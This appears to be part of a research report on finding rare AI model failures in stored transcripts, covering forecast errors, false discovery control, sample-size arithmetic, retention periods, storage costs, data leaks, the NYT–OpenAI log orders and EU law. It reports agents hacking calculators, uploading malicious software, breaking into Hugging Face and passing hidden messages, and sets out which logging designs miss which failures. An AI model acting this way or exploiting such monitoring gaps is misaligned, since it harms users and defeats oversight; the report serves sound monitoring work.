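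The simulation's largest error was in predicting the rate of calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, rather than from changes in what users asked. OpenAI has since replaced the part of the system that it suspects was mainly responsible.

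An error this large can also make a new failure harder to discover. Ten cases would take about 28,000 replies to appear at the real rate, but almost 600,000 at the simulated rate. If calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.4, the audit might well have missed it.

OpenAI doesn't expect its current simulation method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only one reply per conversation. Adding more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but a single reply can't show a problem that develops over hours of an agent's work.

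### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, released with the users' consent. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through several OpenAI models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

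In Williams and colleagues' analysis, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, even though people had written those prompts at least a year before the model existed. An outside researcher with access to the model's tool calls could therefore probably have produced examples without private logs.

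WildChat is much less useful for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. By one measure, forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the other categories.

Sheahan and Carroll also tried a judge model without a fixed list of failures. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any responses it rated as misaligned. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The researchers caution that both methods may mostly measure general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking doesn't show whether the judge would detect a new type of failure, but the judge's written descriptions could be a starting point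 for finding one.

### Chance findings and how to remove them

Software that compares thousands of clusters is especially prone to chance findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that use language models to look for patterns in another model's behaviour. The methods' false discovery rates, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, were often between 40% and 95%.

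The standard remedy is to look for patterns in one half of the data and test them on the other. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split their collections of texts this way in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, and their system had no access to the half used to check its proposals.

For example, a developer might sort conversations with an old and a new model into 4,000 clusters and ask which became more common. Suppose 20 really did, and the test detects 80% of real increases but also flags 1% of clusters that haven't changed:

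| | Real increases | Chance findings |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters compared | 20 | 3,980 |
| Flagged in the first half | 16 | 40 |
| Flagged again in the second half | 13 | 0.4 |

After the first half, the developer has 56 candidates, 71% of which are mistakes. After the second, it has about 13, probably with at most one mistake, but it has lost seven real increases.

Pope and colleagues use a more flexible threshold for the second step, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the candidates by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong:

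keep the top k candidates, where k is the largest rank with p-value ≤ (k ÷ number of candidates) × target false discovery rate

With 56 candidates and a target of 5%, the developer could keep the top 13 if the thirteenth had a p-value of at most 1.2%.

When Madras and colleagues used half of their queries to find patterns and half to test them, the false discovery rate fell to about the 10% they were aiming for, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Their new procedure, DISCO, recovers some of this loss because it doesn't require researchers to fix the number of candidates in advance.

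The two halves have to be independent. Pope and colleagues keep all answers to the same prompt in one half. A developer with stored logs should also keep each user's conversations in one half, and probably those from the same incident. Otherwise a single broken tool could affect both halves and look like a lasting change in the model.

Splitting the data doesn't reveal the cause of a difference, since a change in what users ask will also show up in both halves.

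A single transcript of a severe failure, such as an agent publishing malicious software, is enough to justify action without this kind of test. The developer needs the second half of the data to claim that something happens more often with one model or in one setting, but it would be a mistake to discard a serious case because it occurred in only one half.

### What the methods have found so far

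The tests of these methods mostly involve behaviours that are far more common than the failures a developer would most like to find:

| Method | What it had to find | How common it was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Topics of artificial chats | Every chat had one | 94% in the right category |
| Hodoscope | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 1.1% of actions | First case after about 4 actions |
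| Describing differences | Hidden personas | Could affect every answer | Found in every run |
| Features | Odd combinations in texts | 10 of 1,000 texts | Recovered |
| Deployment simulation | Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | Highest misalignment rate in OpenAI's comparison | Would have been found |

None of these tests shows how many rare behaviours a method would find, such as those with a rate of 5 per 100,000. A developer could measure this by hiding a few dozen invented failures of different kinds in a large set of real transcripts and giving the set to analysts who don't know what to look for. The result would still depend on how closely the invented failures resembled real ones.

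The discoveries in real data are useful but modest. Clio exposed networks of abusive accounts, and Hodoscope found a flaw in a benchmark. Neither revealed a serious new misbehaviour by a model in customers' conversations, which is a reason to treat these methods as promising rather than proven. Companies may, however, have made discoveries they haven't published.

### Failures that no single transcript shows

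Some failures appear only when an analyst compares many transcripts. Suppose a model recommends one of two equally good products 55% of the time. Each answer is reasonable by itself, so an auditing model that reads one transcript at a time would find nothing wrong. But 1,000 answers would include about 550 recommendations for that product instead of 500, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The developer could detect this by comparing features or clusters, if they happened to compare the right conversations.

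Cooperation between agents can be just as hard to see. A message that one of OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory might look like an ordinary file until an analyst connects it with the agent that read it. Similarly, the evidence for the spam accounts that Clio found was the resemblance between conversations.

In other cases, the evidence isn't in the transcripts. A confident false statement about a medicine can look like a true one unless the reviewer checks it against another source. Tamkin and colleagues point out that conversations don't show what people do afterwards. If a user follows bad advice and never returns, the developer may have a complete transcript and still not know that anyone was harmed.

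## How many records are needed, what they cost and how long to keep them

No search method can find a failure if the stored records contain no example of it. Whether they contain an example of a rare failure depends on how many records the developer kept, how it chose them and how soon it deleted them.

### What a sample with no cases proves

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of all turns, and a reviewer reads N turns chosen at random. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − p)^N, which comes to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ N. This gives the rule of three:

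no cases in N records means, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3 ÷ N

A reviewer who reads 1,000 turns and finds nothing can therefore conclude that the rate is below 300 per 100,000. This is a weak result, because 19 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4 were rarer than that.

For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for any confidence level.

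Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that don't appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero.

By the same arithmetic, a developer must keep about 3 ÷ p turns to have a 95% chance of storing at least one example of a failure that occurs in a fraction p of turns. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, that is about 8,500 turns.

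### How OpenAI arrived at 2.86 per 100,000

Williams and colleagues used stricter criteria than the rule of three to set the rate in their prediction about new types of misalignment in GPT-5.4. They relied on their audit to recognise a new type only if the sample contained at least ten examples of it. They also allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them.

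Dividing the 5% equally leaves 0.5% for each type. This is safe because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

The next step is to find how common a type must be for fewer than ten examples to turn up only 0.5% of the time. The number of rare events in a large random sample follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, then:

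chance of exactly k cases = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Adding this up for k from 0 to 9 gives the chance of fewer than ten cases, which is 46% when the expected number is 10, 5% when it is 15.7, and 0.5% when it is 20. A type therefore has to occur at a rate of at least 20 ÷ N to produce 20 expected cases, or 2.86 per 100,000 turns when N is about 700,000.

Most of the increase from 3 to 20 comes from requiring ten examples instead of one. Allowing for several types matters much less. With 100 possible types instead of ten, the 20 would rise only to about 24.

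| Rate of the failure | Turns for a 95% chance of one example | Turns to meet OpenAI's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 35.2 per 100,000 (calculator hacking in GPT-5.4) | 8,500 | 57,000 |
| 2.86 per 100,000 | 105,000 | 700,000 |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 20 million |
| 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 200 million |

A failure that occurs once in 10 million turns would need a sample almost 300 times as large as OpenAI's. The sample of 700,000 had only about a 7% chance of containing one case. Such a failure can still matter, because at a billion turns a day it would happen 100 times a day.

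These figures assume the developer picks individual turns at random from all traffic. If it instead stores everything from a few randomly chosen accounts, the same number of turns is less informative. For example, suppose a failure comes in bursts of five turns from the same user. A sample expected to contain twenty cases would then contain only four bursts on average, and the chance of storing fewer than ten cases would rise from 0.5% to 9%.

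The sampling period also affects which failures a sample can detect. OpenAI's sample covered the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, so it can't rule out failures introduced by later changes to the system prompt. A failure that lasted only one of the 14 days would have needed a rate of about 40 per 100,000 that day to reach the threshold.

### What happens if the audit misses half

The calculation also assumes that the audit has perfect recall for any type with at least ten examples in the sample. If its recall is only 50%, the consequences depend on which half it misses.

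If the audit has only a 50% chance of recognising each case, independently of the others, and ten recognised cases are still needed, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000 unless the developer doubles the sample to 1.4 million turns. If one recognised case is enough to make people look for more, the lower recall does almost no harm. With 20 expected cases, the audit would recognise ten on average and none only about once in 22,000 samples.

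Alternatively, the audit might recognise half of all types reliably and never recognise the others. The chance of missing a given type then rises from 0.5% to about 50%, and stays there however many turns the developer stores. This is probably more realistic when a language model does the audit, because a model that mistakes one case for normal behaviour will tend to make the same mistake with similar cases. Claude Opus 4.6 made this kind of mistake when it described copying from a project's history as routine.

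When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied for how long. The same questions apply to an audit of transcripts that finds no failures, and a larger sample helps only with the question about numbers. To find out how thorough the audit is, a developer has to test it on transcripts known to contain failures.

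### Keeping a random sample

Companies that run large web services had to choose which records to keep long before AI developers did. They use distributed tracing, which records a request's path through the machines that handle it. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that one traced request at Facebook produces several megabytes of data and the company captures about a billion traces a day. Most operators therefore trace only a small random share of requests. Jaeger, a widely used tracing tool, traces 0.1% by default, and some companies trace 0.001%.

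The rule of three applies directly only to a random sample. A random sample also provides a representative record of ordinary behaviour for later comparisons. But a 0.1% sample has only a 0.1% chance of containing a failure that happens once.

Random sampling can also break up records that belong together. Zhang and colleagues stress that a partial trace is of little use, so every machine has to make the same decision about whether to keep a given request. Developers can do this by hashing each session's identifier, which always turns the same identifier into the same random-looking number, and keeping the sessions with the lowest 1% of numbers. A subagent's session should use the identifier of the agent that started it. Otherwise the developer may keep the subagent's work and discard the instructions it was following.

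Failures that involve several independent agents are harder to preserve. With a 1% sample of agents, the developer keeps both the sender and the reader of only one message in 10,000. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board that OpenAI's agents used. If each had one reader, that sample would contain both sides of about seven exchanges.

### Keeping more of the risky traffic

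A developer can store more examples of some failures, without storing more records overall, by keeping a larger share of the sessions that look risky. Suppose it has 100 million sessions and can keep 1 million. A simple rule marks 1 million sessions as risky, perhaps because a tool failed or the task involved computer security. The developer keeps half of these and one in 198 of the other 99 million.

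| | Cases in all traffic | Expected in a random 1% sample | Expected when favouring risky sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mostly in risky sessions | 160 risky, 40 ordinary | 2 | 80 |
| Failure only in ordinary sessions | 200 ordinary | 2 | 1 |

The stored records now exaggerate how common the first failure is. To correct for this, the developer gives each stored case a weight:

estimated number of cases = sum, over all stored cases, of 1 ÷ (the chance of keeping that session)

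Each stored risky case counts as 2 in the estimate, and each stored ordinary case counts as 198. For the first failure, the developer would typically store 80 risky cases and no ordinary ones, giving an estimate of 160. About one time in five, it would also store at least one ordinary case, and just one would raise the estimate to 358. The estimates average 200, which is the true number, but any one estimate can be far off.

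Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same principle to a model's answers. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely and sample answers from the altered model. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

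The method works only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. Similarly, a developer that stores traffic selectively has to give every session some chance of being kept. If it saved only sessions in which a tool failed, most sessions with calculator hacking would have no chance of being stored, and weighting the stored sessions could not correct for the missing ones.

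Even good filters discard some real cases. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which a fast classifier screens records before a language model judges them. The classifier scored 1.37 million records as too unlikely to match to be worth judging. In production, 0.42% of those records had counted as matches, making up about 4% of all matches. Users had described what that system was meant to find, and a filter for failures that nobody has described could miss a much larger share.

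A developer can also learn more from the records it already has by replaying them many times, because one stored answer shows little about what the model might do if given the same request again. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

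Replaying each request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues examine partly written answers and devote more of the sampling to those that seem likely to end in the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from 100 to 1,000 test queries to as many as 90,000. Like Angell and colleagues' method, both approaches need a definition of the harmful result, so they are better at measuring known rare failures than at finding new ones.

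### Holding everything briefly

In Hindsight, the system Zhang and colleagues built, each machine writes full details of every request to its memory and overwrites the oldest details when the memory fills up. Each machine also records a "breadcrumb" showing which machine a request came from. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or a very slow reply, it sends a trigger. A coordinator then follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine and has each one save its part of the record before it is overwritten.

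The researchers tested Hindsight on a network of 93 services modelled on data from Alibaba, with 1% of requests marked as unusual. Hindsight saved 99–100% of the unusual requests, compared with about 1% for a random 1% sample, and it reduced the network's peak capacity by less than 3.5%. They also tried sending all the data to a central collector and choosing what to save there. This saved almost every unusual request at 1,000 requests a second but only 28% at 3,000, because the collector couldn't keep up.

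The test program itself marked the unusual requests and sent the triggers, so the result shows that Hindsight can collect records of a problem quickly once something has detected it, but provides little evidence about detection. Other tests used real symptoms, such as errors and slow replies, which are easy for a program to recognise, but misbehaviour by a language model often has no such symptom.

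The trigger also has to come soon, so a user's complaint would arrive far too late. With Hindsight's default of 1 GB of memory per machine, records last about a minute. In a test with 100 MB, it saved over 90% of the records it needed if the trigger came up to three seconds late, but less than 20% if it came 6.4 seconds late.

Hindsight can save related requests as well as the one with the symptom. In one test, when a request waited unusually long in a queue, the system also saved the ten requests before it, including the slow one that had caused the delay. Similarly, when a security alert concerns one agent, an AI developer could save the sessions of all agents that share its package store.

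The table applies the three designs to failures from 2025 and 2026.

| Failure | Random 1% sample | Favouring risky sessions | Saving on a symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Many examples | Fewer examples, but probably enough | Lost: replies looked normal to software |
| Calculator hacking | Many examples | Fewer examples, but probably enough | Lost: no error |
| Claude's upload of malicious software, a single run | 99% chance of losing it | Likely to survive if hacking tests count as risky | Probably lost: PyPI removed the package, but no alert reached Anthropic |
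| Messages between OpenAI's agents | Fragments | Likely to survive if hacking tests count as risky | Saved from the first alert that someone acts on; earlier weeks lost |

Each design loses different failures, so a developer can combine the three designs. A random sample covers common failures that look normal, and the other two add rare cases that look risky or set off an alarm. All three would probably lose a rare failure that looks normal, and the developer would have to keep nearly everything to preserve it.

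### Storage is cheap and reading is expensive

Keeping nearly all text is affordable. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so a 1,000-token turn takes up about 4 KB, roughly a thousandth the size of one of Facebook's traces.

Activations are much larger than text. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 produces 655,360 numbers per token, counting one set per layer. At 2 bytes per number, that is 1.3 MB per token, about 330,000 times the size of the text.

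The next table shows the estimated cost of keeping and reviewing 200 million turns, enough to meet OpenAI's standard for a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The prices are all round-number assumptions because they vary between providers and change quickly.

| Cost | Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the text for a year | 1,000 tokens a turn; $0.02 per GB per month | $192 |
| Having a small model read everything once | $0.10 per million tokens | $20,000 |
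| Having a strong model read everything once | $2 per million tokens | $400,000 |
| Having people check false alarms | 0.1% of harmless turns flagged; 5 minutes each; $60 an hour | $1 million |
| Storing all activations for a year | 1.3 MB a token; $0.02 per GB per month | $63 million |

For text, review costs far more than storage. Even with the small model, reading a transcript once costs as much as storing it for about 100 years. Backup copies and search indexes might make storage ten times as expensive, but a single reading would still cost as much as about ten years of storage.

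Human review is the largest cost for text, but the amount depends heavily on how often the grader wrongly flags a turn. If that rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, checking false alarms would cost $100,000. It can therefore be worth paying a strong model to recheck what a small model flags before people review it.

At these prices, a service with a billion turns a day could keep a year of text for about $29,000 a month. Agent sessions are more expensive to store because each may contain 100,000 tokens or more, but a year of text from a million such sessions a day would still cost about $2,900 a month. Images, uploaded files and copies of a user's code can take up far more space than the text and might well need sampling.

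Storing activations for a million tokens would cost about 86 cents a day. If running the text through the model again costs $2, recomputing the activations becomes cheaper than storing them after a little over two days. Storing activations from only one layer would cut the cost to about one cent a day, which could make sense for a small set of important sessions.

A thorough review can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their independent investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in AI model credits to study the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 a transcript. That total includes experiments, and the transcripts were extremely long. Even at 10 million tokens each, storing all of them would have cost about a dollar a month.

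No developer could afford such depth on a large scale. If the average transcript in Anthropic's wider search had 20,000 tokens, reading the 9.2 million that passed the filter with a strong model at $2 per million tokens would cost about $370,000, and reading all 481 million would cost $19 million. At $300 per transcript, even the filtered set would cost almost $2.8 billion.

A developer that already has a description of a failure can save money by estimating its frequency before searching for every case. SignalCount draws at most 1,000 records at random, scores them with its fast classifier and multiplies the average probability by the total number of records. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues calculate that having the language model judge every record in a set of more than 500,000 would cost about 1,100 times as much. The range given with each estimate contained the right number 92% of the time.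 But 1,000 records are too few for the failures that matter most here, because even if the sample contained no cases, the rate could still be as high as 300 per 100,000 by the rule of three.

Because storage costs little, a developer can sensibly keep many more records than it can review. Anthropic found its first three incidents in transcripts that had cost very little to keep and had been useless until there was a reason to read them.

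### How long records have to last

A retention period is how long a developer keeps a record before deleting it. It serves the same purpose as Hindsight's minute of memory, but over months. If the developer keeps all text for 90 days, it can still save the relevant sessions when an alert, complaint or news report arrives within that time.

The table compares three retention periods with how long it took to discover the failure in known cases. It shows whether records of the failure's first occurrence would still have existed when someone recognised the failure.

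| Case | First occurrence and recognition | Delay in days | Kept 30 days | Kept 90 days | Kept a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to July 20, 2026 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code discards earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's routing bug | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 30 | Barely | Yes | Yes |
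| OpenAI's message board | May 12 to July 19, 2026 | 68 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April to July 24, 2026 | 85–114 | No | Only if it happened after about April 24 | Yes |
| Agents on the German wiki | May 24 to September 4, 2026 | 103 | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January to August 2026 | 182–242 | No | No | Yes |

The recognition date for the two software bugs is the date of the fix, because Anthropic had found the cause by then. For the wiki, it is the date of publication, though OpenAI may have known earlier.

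Keeping records for 30 days would have been enough for two or three of the seven cases, and 90 days for four or five. A year would have covered all seven, but that is partly because of how people found them. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident by reading a transcript it had kept. If a developer deletes everything after 90 days, it can't find older failures in its transcripts, so its records would seem to show that 90 days is long enough.

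Losing the records of a failure's first occurrence is less serious when the failure continues. On July 19, a 30-day store would still have held everything since June 19, including the whole attack on Hugging Face, but it would have lost the first five weeks of messages, which show how the behaviour began. Anthropic's fourth incident was a single run, so deleting its records would have left no record of the failure.

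Developers also need to keep records for longer than the delays in the table, because they usually want to compare a failure with normal behaviour from before it began. The message board case would have required 98 days of records, including 30 days for comparison. OpenAI traced related files back to April 20, 90 days before the July 19 alert. Even without a comparison period, a 90-day limit would have started deleting that evidence the day after the alert.

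Records also have to be kept until the investigation is over. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a more complete set of transcripts on their third visit, on August 15 and 16. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from runs that began on or after July 7, and the period they studied ended on July 13. Under a strict 30-day limit, everything from that period would have been deleted by August 12. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents initially runs for eight weeks, and the oldest transcript from those incidents dates from January. A developer should therefore stop deleting related records as soon as it suspects a failure.

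Transcripts of test runs can be kept longer than customers' conversations. If each of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July search contained a million tokens, storing all the text would cost about $11 a month. Anthropic says that these tests run on infrastructure with no access to customer data, so privacy is a much weaker reason to delete them. Under a 180-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript of its fourth incident, a single run from January, before it found the incident in August.

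A developer could keep the text of all customer conversations for 90 days and a random 1% of them for longer. The 1% sample would still show when a common behaviour such as calculator hacking began. But it would have only a 1% chance of including any particular one-off failure, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's computer while working for a customer.

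## Privacy costs, legal limits and ways to learn from records while exposing less

Storing 90 days of everyone's conversations costs little, but it creates a large collection of private information that thieves can steal and courts can demand. At a billion turns a day, a complete breach would expose 90 billion turns under a 90-day retention limit and 365 billion under a one-year limit.

### When stored conversations leak

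In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz needed only minutes to find a database that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left open for anyone to query without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

The exposed table held ordinary telemetry. Each entry recorded the time and the internal service that produced it. Outsiders also had full control over the database, so an attacker might have been able to alter or delete entries as well as read them. That would have made the logs unreliable for investigating anything else.

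A larger leak involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The files contained complete chat histories, including requests for help with suicide.

In October 2026, 302.ai, another service that resells access to AI models, left files open on the internet. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. Nobody has confirmed that criminals found the files.

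All three companies had left their storage unprotected. Two were intermediaries, so even a model developer with excellent security may have no control over copies of the conversations held elsewhere.

Conversations can leak even if the provider stores nothing. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake secrets, such as keys to empty cloud accounts. Anyone who used a key must have got it from the prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, attackers used secrets stolen from three providers, none of which had noticed the theft. Some of the stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" flag, which tells the provider not to store them. Dragos thinks the attacker in the largest theft copied requests as they arrived, before any retention rule could apply.

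Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Someone posted one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it. Customers can't see what a provider stores, but they can put fake secrets in their prompts to detect some violations of its privacy promises.

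### The court orders on ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI models without permission. Other news organisations joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The court orders OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete |
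| September 26, 2025 | The duty to preserve new conversations ends |
| November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations |
| January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds that order |
| March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million more |
| July 2026 | The news organisations ask the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence |

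OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use the models. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no records of their conversations.

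Willison (2025) notes that even after the order ended, logs OpenAI had already saved would remain accessible, and the company would have to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was still holding some user data from April to September of that year in a separate, locked system.

The plaintiffs first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later agreed to 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as randomly chosen consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to use text searches to find the conversations related to the plaintiffs' articles and hand over only those. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) cited the plaintiffs' own estimate that such conversations made up 0.001–0.006% of the total, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

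Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations because the unrelated ones could also bear on its defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting how the parties use the material. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein found she had adequately balanced privacy against relevance. OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied.

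The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts gained access to about 15 times as many conversations as Williams and colleagues analysed in their study of misbehaviour.

The additional 88 million logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as recently discovered and report that the parties still had to discuss privacy protections. As of November 2, 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on whether to decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

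OpenAI and the plaintiffs also disagree about how easily the company can search its archive. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old conversations, which leaves only a little metadata, such as the date, searchable. It said that finding every mention of "The New York Times" would require decompressing billions of conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the plaintiffs' July motion accuses OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs. The lawyer for eight of the newspapers told O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, that the company had spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search.

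If OpenAI's description is right, its archive poses all the privacy risks of broad logging but is slow to search when a new failure is discovered. Decompressing a random sample would find common failures but not very rare ones.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. He adds that data minimisation includes not keeping data longer than necessary. Earlier deletion would have left less data for the court's order to cover, but it would also have removed evidence of ChatGPT's behaviour that newspapers' lawyers or safety researchers could use.

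### Whether people hold back when they expect a record

If users censor themselves, a developer's logs give a distorted picture of how people use the model. There is little direct evidence that chatbot users do this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* describes organisations rushing to adopt zero-retention agreements after the preservation order, but this doesn't show whether their employees changed what they type.

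Better evidence comes from Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined views of 48 terrorism-related articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views dropped immediately, and a rising trend turned into a decline. The study suggests that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching. It can't show how large the effect would be for chatbots, because it concerned government surveillance and reading rather than a company's logs and private conversation.

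OpenAI could look for self-censorship in its own data. The preservation order became widely known in early June 2025 and didn't cover Enterprise or Edu accounts. If conversations about health or legal trouble then became less common among ordinary users but not among Edu users, self-censorship would be a plausible explanation.

Self-censorship would matter most for failures in sensitive conversations. If people stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts, for example, a developer would have fewer examples of the model replying unsafely to such messages, and the measured failure rate might fall even though the model had not improved.

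### What European law limits and what it requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts logging when someone could connect the records to a person. The EU AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(b) | Collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and don't use it in ways incompatible with them |
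| GDPR, Article 5(1)(c) | Limit the data to what those purposes need |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | Keep it in identifiable form no longer than the purposes need |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Build high-risk systems so that they automatically record events relevant to finding risks and monitoring operation |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems keep the logs they control for at least six months |
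| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations using these systems also keep the logs they control for at least six months |

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's logging duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

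The two laws conflict less than they might seem to. The six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and Article 12 requires a record of events, not necessarily the full text of conversations. A company might satisfy Article 12 with metadata and a few selected fields. Those records would be cheaper and more private, but they could easily miss a failure like calculator hacking. General-purpose chatbots and coding agents usually fall outside these duties unless someone uses them for a high-risk purpose.

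Six months is also shorter than some discovery delays, including the one for Anthropic's fourth incident.

### Whether "finding unknown failures" is a specified purpose

A developer that keeps conversations to look for unforeseen failures can't say in advance what it is looking for, which makes it hard to meet the GDPR's requirement to specify a purpose.

Developers can argue that the purpose of logging can be specific even when the failure isn't. For example, "detecting malfunctions in this coding agent" identifies the product and the use of the data. Security teams already keep logs without knowing which attack will come next, and recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, which would be hard to do properly while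 looking only for failures already described.

*Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*, from the group that then represented EU data protection authorities, gives "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. Looking for unknown failures is a similarly broad purpose, and it also makes data minimisation difficult. Almost any field could turn out to matter, so the purpose could justify collecting everything and keeping it forever.

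In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-77/21 that a company may store customers' data in a new database to run tests and correct errors if this is compatible with the original purpose, but may not keep it longer than the tests and corrections require. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault and then failed to delete it. About 18 months later, an ethical hacker gained access to the details of some 322,000 people.

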